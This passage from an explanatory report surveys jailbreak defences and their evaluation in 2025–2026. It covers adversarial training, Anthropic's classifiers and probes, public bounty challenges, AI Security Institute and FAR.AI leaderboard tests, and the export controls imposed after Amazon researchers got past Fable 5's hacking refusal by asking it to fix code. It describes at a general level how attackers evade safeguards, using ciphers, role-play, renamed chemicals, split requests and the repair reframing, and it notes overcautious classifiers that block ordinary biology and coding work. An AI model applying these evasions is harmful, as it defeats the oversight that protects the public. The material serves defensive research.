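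The researchers used about 100 pairs per model, plus 100 ordinary requests. They then trained a new attacker against each defended model. The attacker, a language model with 7 billion parameters, practised on 15 harmful requests and then attacked those and 85 new ones. It had 40 attempts at each request, and a single success counted. The table also gives the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

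| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 75.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 69.6% | 66.9% |

This is the best evidence that training alone can work. The attacker could adapt to each defence and had 40 attempts per request, yet it almost always failed on three of the five models. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with a chain of thought that argued for complying, all five models still refused at least 98% of the time. When they also supplied the first sentence of a harmful answer on Qwen3-8B, the model refused all 82 requests, so its refusals were clearly not shallow in Qi's sense.

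The evidence has several gaps. Shah and colleagues did not try attacks that use the model's gradients, which they acknowledge might succeed. They tested the models with fixed prompts and trained programs, but not with skilled people. The attacking model was fairly small and made only about 1,800 attempts during its training. On GPT-OSS-20B it did slightly worse than the fixed prompts, which succeeded 4.5% of the time. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a strong adaptive attacker should do at least as well as a list of old prompts. With only 100 requests per model, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 4%.

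The same method was much weaker against prompt injection. With eight attempts per task, a trained attacker succeeded on 37% of tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, 59% for Qwen3-8B and 96% for Gemma-4-E4B. The method also lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points. For GPT-OSS-20B, a simpler method that trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts also cut the success rate to 1% and lowered the MMLU score by only 2.4 points, but it did worse on the other four models.

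Someone with the parameters of an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak. Shah and colleagues found that the defence training had shifted Qwen3-8B's internal states in roughly a single direction. Adding that shift to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made it comply with most of them. They could only partly reproduce this on three of the other models.

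The researchers who adapted the defence reported all these figures, just as the designers of circuit breakers reported the low rates for theirs in 2024. The figures alone do not show that the defence can withstand independent attackers.

### Counting the attacker's computing

A defence that can be broken may still be useful if breaking it takes enough effort. In *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026), Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues proposed measuring how much computing an attack needs, as cryptographers do. If an attacker has ten attempts, the success rate is the same for a model that fails on the first attempt as for one that fails on the tenth.

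They estimate the number of arithmetic operations in one run of a model as

2 · N · L

where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 300 tokens, that is about 4.8 trillion operations. One step of GCG tests 128 candidate suffixes and also computes a gradient, so it costs far more than sending a prompt once. The researchers add up the cost of each attack, including the attacking model and the judge, and record how much computing it takes to succeed on half of the harmful requests.

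To see what safety training contributes, they compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received additional reinforcement learning for safety. Each attack had up to ten steps per request, and computing is in trillions of operations:

| Attack | Success, original | Success, extra safety training | Computing for half, original | Computing for half, extra safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates from 2023 | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
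| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |

The extra training increased the resources needed for the templates by about 16% and for PAIR by about 43%, but stopped neither. It also made GCG succeed on most requests, whereas GCG had failed on most of them against the original model. GCG still required the most resources of the attacks.

In a second comparison, more training again did not always help. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The copy trained only on example answers was the hardest to attack, and PAIR succeeded on 42% of requests to it. After two more stages, which used preferences between answers and problems with checkable solutions, PAIR succeeded on 79%. The success rate of the templates rose from 50% to 90%. Later training can therefore make a model less safe than it was when a developer tested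 it at an earlier stage.

Larger models take more computing to attack. GCG needed 20 times as much computing to succeed on half of the requests to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as it did with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Most of this increase comes from running the larger model, which has 14 times as many parameters and so needs about 14 times as much computing for each step of the attack. Legitimate use of the larger model also takes more computing for the same reason. The templates needed only 2.8 times as much computing on the larger model.

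These attacks also took little time in absolute terms. GCG took between 3 and 10 hours on a single graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. PAIR and the templates took less than 20 seconds per request.

Whether an attack's resource requirements matter depends on the attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender only needs to make attacks demanding enough to deter realistic opponents, not achieve perfect robustness. Nasr and colleagues reply in effect that a defence is not secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day, since attackers can rent such a cluster. Deterrence is also harder when a jailbreak can be reused. FAR.AI spent about 15 minutes on its DeepSeek jailbreak because someone else had already found it.

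FAR.AI applied the same idea to commercial models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Both did far better than DeepSeek and Kimi, but Claude's result can't be credited to training alone, because Anthropic also protects it with safeguard classifiers.

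## Classifiers placed around the model, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic developed safeguard classifiers because safety training had left its models easy to jailbreak. In tests from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of its leading models, gave harmful answers to 86% of a large set of jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's blog post on the results, conceded that researchers had described such attacks over ten years earlier and that the company knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in commercial use. Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to release models that could help with such weapons only if its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

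A classifier can help even if it is as easy to fool as the model, because the attacker has to fool both with the same text. Suppose 10% of jailbreaks get past the model's training and 10% get past the classifier. Only 1% get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% still do if they make the same mistakes. OpenAI trains its GPT-5.6 models and its classifiers separately to refuse and to detect misuse, so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses. An adaptive attacker will look for prompts on which both fail, so the true rate is probably higher than multiplying the two rates suggests.

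### Why the target is universal jailbreaks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the blog post, concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Someone without scientific training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need detailed answers to many questions, and could not tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that works on one question in five would be of little use to them.

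Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of N steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They stress that this is only an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult. OpenAI argues similarly about hacking, where an attack may take hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed a new jailbreak, the attack would take a great deal of work.

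Willison was disappointed that Anthropic asked its testers to find a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. His objection matters most for attackers with some expertise, who may be missing only one or two steps.

### Written rules and invented examples

The "constitution" in the name is a list of plain-English rules for what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, the rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.

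Anthropic used a language model without safety training to write questions about every category on the list, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Other programs translated and reworded these examples, or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another language model invented new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers added harmless questions written by contractors to reduce false alarms. They fine-tuned two Claude models of the same size or smaller on this collection, one to check the user's messages and one to check the answers. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can revise the rules and generate new training examples.

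The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. With y equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ for the estimate after t tokens, training minimises

λ · (loss for predicting the next token) + Σ loss(y, pₜ)

The sum covers every position in the answer, which trains the classifier to recognise a harmful answer early. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier good at predicting text. The program stops the answer if pₜ rises above a threshold. Because one high estimate ends the answer for good, the researchers gradually replaced pₜ during training with the highest estimate so far in the answer.

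The input classifier blocks harmful requests and prompts meant to set up a code between the user and the model. Otherwise, an attacker could ask for an answer in a form that the output classifier can't decode.

### Two months of private attacks

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people, told them how the system worked, and gave them ten forbidden questions. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a range of 3,200 to 7,400.

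None of the 113 reports that participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, the best participant succeeded on six questions across all their reports. Many high scores came from weaknesses in the grading. Participants rewrote a question until it was nearly harmless, or got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points.

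The researchers also ran a random sample of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
| Model with safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

All the rates are low, probably because so many participants changed the meaning of the questions. In the same experiment, however, safety training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the model without it, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest.

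The prototype was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website. For a second version, the researchers used smaller classifiers, wrote many more rules about harmless content and reset the thresholds. In a test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, these classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts included attack methods missing from the classifiers' training data, but nobody had refined the prompts by trial and error against this version. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, though refusals of chemistry questions rose more noticeably. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

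### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a model guarded by the classifiers. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried it, and 339 got past at least one question. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours on it in total.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants or teams did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Another was borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and rework the method for other questions. The successful attackers hid text in ciphers, used role-play, replaced the names of chemicals with harmless words, or planted instructions meant to mislead the classifiers. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

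The demonstration was easier to break than a real product for two reasons. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the chemistry to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have retrained them or investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. The classifiers had made universal jailbreaks rare and laborious to find, but independent attackers who could read how the defence worked still found one within a week.

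### Reading both sides of the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced the next version in January 2026 and described two kinds of attack that had exploited the separation between the input and output checks. In the first, the attacker scatters a harmful request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and has the model put them together. In the second, the model answers in coded language, such as calling chemicals food flavourings, which looks harmless to a classifier that doesn't receive the question.

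The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more computing than the old pair. To reduce this, they added a first classifier that needs less computing, checks every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

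In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*. As the model writes, the probe converts its internal states, h, into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Because the model already computes h, the probe adds almost no computation. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system then averages the two scores. The probe and the exchange classifier share fewer mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

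Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by paying people to attack them. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives:

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused | Computing, relative to the first design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
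| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system clearly saves computation. Anthropic estimates that it uses roughly 1% as much as running the model does. The evidence that it is also the most robust system is weaker. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is hardly different from the 1.8 or so expected if it were exactly as vulnerable as the exchange classifier. Its refusal rate is far below the 0.38% of a year earlier, but two of the other new designs in the table refused slightly less.

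No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage design, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the paid programme did find some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its answers. Image research gives some reason to doubt this, because Tramèr and colleagues got past several detectors by giving an altered picture the same internal activity as an ordinary one. They had full access to the network, which users of Claude do not have.

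False alarms also depend on the subject. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, cover hacking as well as biology, and they pass some requests to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. Users soon posted examples of what looked like oversensitive filters.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

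The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has spent years trying to break AI models for the companies that build them. Its researcher Xander Davies reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), that the team had jailbroken every system it had tried, but that some had become much harder to break. One model took about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while a model that followed six months later took over seven hours.

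The latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. The time also varied by type of harm. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for help with biological weapons, but only 10 minutes for other harms that its developer had worked less hard to prevent. This is why a company can truthfully report strong safeguards while people post harmful answers from the same model on social media.

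The institute used data from a public attack competition to test whether more intelligent models are harder to jailbreak, as many researchers had expected. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The summary of the talk gives an R-squared of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training.

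Hours of work are a rough measure, as Davies acknowledged, because they depend on the attackers' skill. His team was also improving its methods, so even a constant time would have meant that defenders had made some progress. In 2026 an automated attack from the institute got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology prompts past the classifiers on three Claude models, according to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

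Old attacks are working less and less often. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks, counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although it had to stop testing Fable 5 early.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars rather than hours. The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. Some carry the harmful request, for example as a gap to fill in a technical document. Others add a false authority, disguise the text, or follow up after the model's first reply. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so the researchers drew 1,000 at random. An experienced attacker then put together another 500 by hand.

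They tried these on up to 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. To save money, they tested each combination on a few requests first and continued only with the promising ones. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the five areas. The automatic judges agreed with people on 89% of a sample of answers. The judges missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

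The researchers tested the latest models in the week of 13 July 2026, apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they had tested two weeks earlier:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
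| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

The cost is the average an attacker would spend trying random combinations until one worked. For Grok 4.5, about one in 16 worked. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, and the limit is roughly the cost of finding a working combination at that rate. The real cost could be far higher, or there may be no universal jailbreak of this kind.

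Dollar figures make models easy to compare, for attackers as well. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others, so the weakest widely available model matters most. Grok 4.5's price falls to $24 for an attacker who only wants help with hacking. But the figures measure how difficult one method of search is, and FAR.AI does not present them as market prices.

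Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because these are expensive to run at this scale. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard therefore reliably identifies poorly defended models, but a score of zero does not show that a model would withstand an adaptive attacker.

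### One model, two results

Jailbreak results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but OpenAI reported in the model's system card, its published account of the model's abilities and safety, that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests. Many took only hours to develop, and some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding a software flaw and writing an attack on it.

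OpenAI had surrounded the model with several layers of safeguards. Probes on its internal states and a fast topic classifier pick out exchanges about biology or hacking. A second language model then reasons about whether the answer breaks the rules, and blocks it if so. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts, and it offers looser limits to security professionals and biologists whose identity it has checked. On a difficult test set, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases but only 80.6% of the hacking cases.

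GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals were slightly weaker than GPT-5.5's. In OpenAI's tests, it gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most serious biology prompts, up from 4.2%, but wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless ones, down from 8.3%. A company can accept this trade-off more easily if it has another layer to catch the extra unsafe answers.

OpenAI also spent over 700,000 hours of processor time searching for universal jailbreaks automatically. With blocking switched off, the best one let the model solve 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks. With blocking on, the model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI improved the safeguards, it solved none. The last result covers only this one attack, which OpenAI already knew about, and the institute found others.

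Several differences between the tests explain the conflicting results:

- The institute could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its rules and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. FAR.AI used the public programming interface, as a customer would.
- The institute's experts could change an attack after each failure, while FAR.AI fixed its combinations in advance.
- The institute included long tasks in which the model uses software tools. FAR.AI scored text replies to one prompt and a few prepared follow-ups.
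- OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that the institute reported before launch, so FAR.AI tested a somewhat stronger system.

The last difference can't explain everything, because the institute expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks. The two groups had also got different results on the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found nothing, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. A configuration problem kept the institute from checking OpenAI's fix.

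Kerckhoffs's rule favours the institute's kind of test, but FAR.AI's test is closer to what most criminals could do. A developer needs both results, because FAR.AI's gives an idea of how many people could break the system and the institute's shows whether anyone can.

### Automated attacks on Claude Fable 5

A third kind of test counts individual harmful answers. Franco did this with two methods, persuasive rewording and automated search. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports success rates for the two methods combined of 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1, which was tested with a different attacking model.

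Among the prompts that got a reply, the search program succeeded on 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's advantage against search came from prompts that got no reply. Persuasion still worked far better on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5. Most successful searches needed only one or two revisions, so searching longer helped the attacker little.

These results are compatible with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks. Franco's requests covered ten kinds of harm, including fraud, misinformation and psychological manipulation, while Anthropic's published classifiers concentrate on weapons and hacking. Each success was also a single answer that might have needed its own prompt, and a model can give hundreds of separate harmful answers while resisting every universal jailbreak that testers try.

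### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak can make a model less capable, which has sometimes reassured defenders. A model that has to decode a cipher, play a character and write its answer in code has more chances to make mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on Claude Opus 4, which answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly. Under two attacks that disguised both the question and the answer, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%.

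Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this loss persists in stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced attackers, to five sets of multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its score. Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

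Much of the difference came from ciphers. Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model can't answer a question it misreads. Wei and colleagues had found that skill with encodings made GPT-4 easier to jailbreak, and the same skill also makes a jailbroken model's answers more useful.

Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required several steps of reasoning. In an early test on a longer task that the model had to complete on its own, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training fell by an average of 40% under some of the jailbreaks. This loss could therefore still protect against some uses. But under OpenAI's best automated jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking score fell only from 83.6% to 83.0%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a leading model much less capable.

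### Models that anyone can download

All these layers depend on the company running the model, which can also vary them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as a single model in two forms, with additional safeguards on the Fable form for general use. Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear about it, although researchers often lack a safe way to tell them (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

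Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers, and the model then has none of this protection. A probe is as easy to leave out as a separate classifier, because the model answers just as well without it. The summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Safety researchers also use models that are less likely to refuse. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to produce the harmful requests and example answers for their leaderboard. They chose open-weight models to rate the requests because commercial models kept refusing. Franco used open-weight models with their refusals removed to generate attacks on Claude.

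## The export controls on Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models after hearing that researchers had jailbroken one of them. It had never before applied such controls to an AI model.

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its classifiers passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

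At the launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It added that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short first test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports from Anthropic's own account of the model that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, the institute had extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out on its own.

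### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first members of Glasswing. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of its release and wrote a report, which Anthropic showed to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security. She described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked several Claude models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code instead, and in several manual steps turned the output into scripts that test the repairs.

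A model has to find a flaw before repairing it. Kahn points out in *‘Fix this code’* (2026) that an attacker could therefore use the same process to look for weaknesses in other people's software. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but the two accounts may describe the same thing, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

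### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security and that it does not discuss those conversations.

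Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. People close to Anthropic said the demand came without warning, in a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. They also said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. President Trump had approved the decision, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

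The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export rules treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

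Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws on technology transfers to cover the mere use of a model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because the law behind it was not written for publicly available AI systems.

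### What the bypass showed

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, it wrote that the demonstration it had seen involved a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. When Anthropic later tested this more fully, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit. The company also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

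Moussouris went further and denied that the safeguards had failed. In her view, the researchers had asked for the work defenders do every day, which is finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Anthropic's strongest models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

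Moussouris also signed the letter, but the other signatories had not read Amazon's report. She believed she was the only outside expert who had, and Anthropic had chosen her. She serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so she was not simply a spokesperson for Anthropic. But the public description of the experiment still depends largely on her and the company.

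Anthropic's comparison also leaves open what Fable 5 would find if someone made the same request about harder code. The researchers had used known or planted flaws, and weaker models could find them too, so the demonstration was of little use to an attacker. But Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. If a request for repairs also got past the classifiers in those cases, the bypass would be much more serious than the report's examples suggest.

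### The case for the government's action

The government did not publish Lutnick's letter, so its reasons are known from leaks and unnamed officials. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Fortune (2026) also lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons.

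The best argument for acting begins with Anthropic's own warning that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and two days after the release, what the administration called a "highly credible trusted partner" told officials that those safeguards had failed. Amazon had a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. The officials could not know whether the reported case was the worst one. A needless suspension would leave users without the model for a few weeks, but a hostile intelligence service that used the model while officials waited would still know about any flaws it had found.

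Officials also complained about Anthropic's response. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as an isolated case. Another official said the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none had passed the level set by Mythos. This partly answers Anthropic's point about its tests on weaker models, because if the worry was what else the bypass might release from a stronger model, it mattered less that a weaker one could repeat the examples.

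The order was poorly suited to addressing the jailbreak. It restricted foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the same request. It also covered Mythos 5, which already lacked Fable 5's hacking safeguards, so a way to bypass those safeguards was no reason to put new restrictions on Mythos 5.

Some officials were already worried about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut the company off when asked. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also poor after an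 earlier dispute over military use of Claude, which had led the administration to tell federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The jailbreak was probably the trigger for the order but not the only reason for it.

### The lifting of the controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. The talks ended two days later without agreement. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department ended the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

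Anthropic's technical remedy was a new safeguard classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how the classifier handles other ways of asking. FAR.AI provided better evidence of broader robustness when it tested Fable 5 two weeks after its return and found no universal jailbreak.

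Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the centre verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this in its announcement.

As a side effect, the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris replied in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She wrote that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use foreign or open-weight models. She also expected other American developers to make their filters too sensitive to avoid facing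 export controls themselves.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Someone who repeated Amazon's experiment might therefore get much the same result from the weaker model. The classifier makes sense as a safeguard on the skills that only Fable 5 has, but it does little to stop people from finding the particular flaws in the report.

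### Biology safeguards in August

Anthropic had been even more cautious about biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that the blocks became a running joke among users.

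In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that define harmless and harmful biology, consulted experts on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional researchers cannot use Fable 5 for much of their work.

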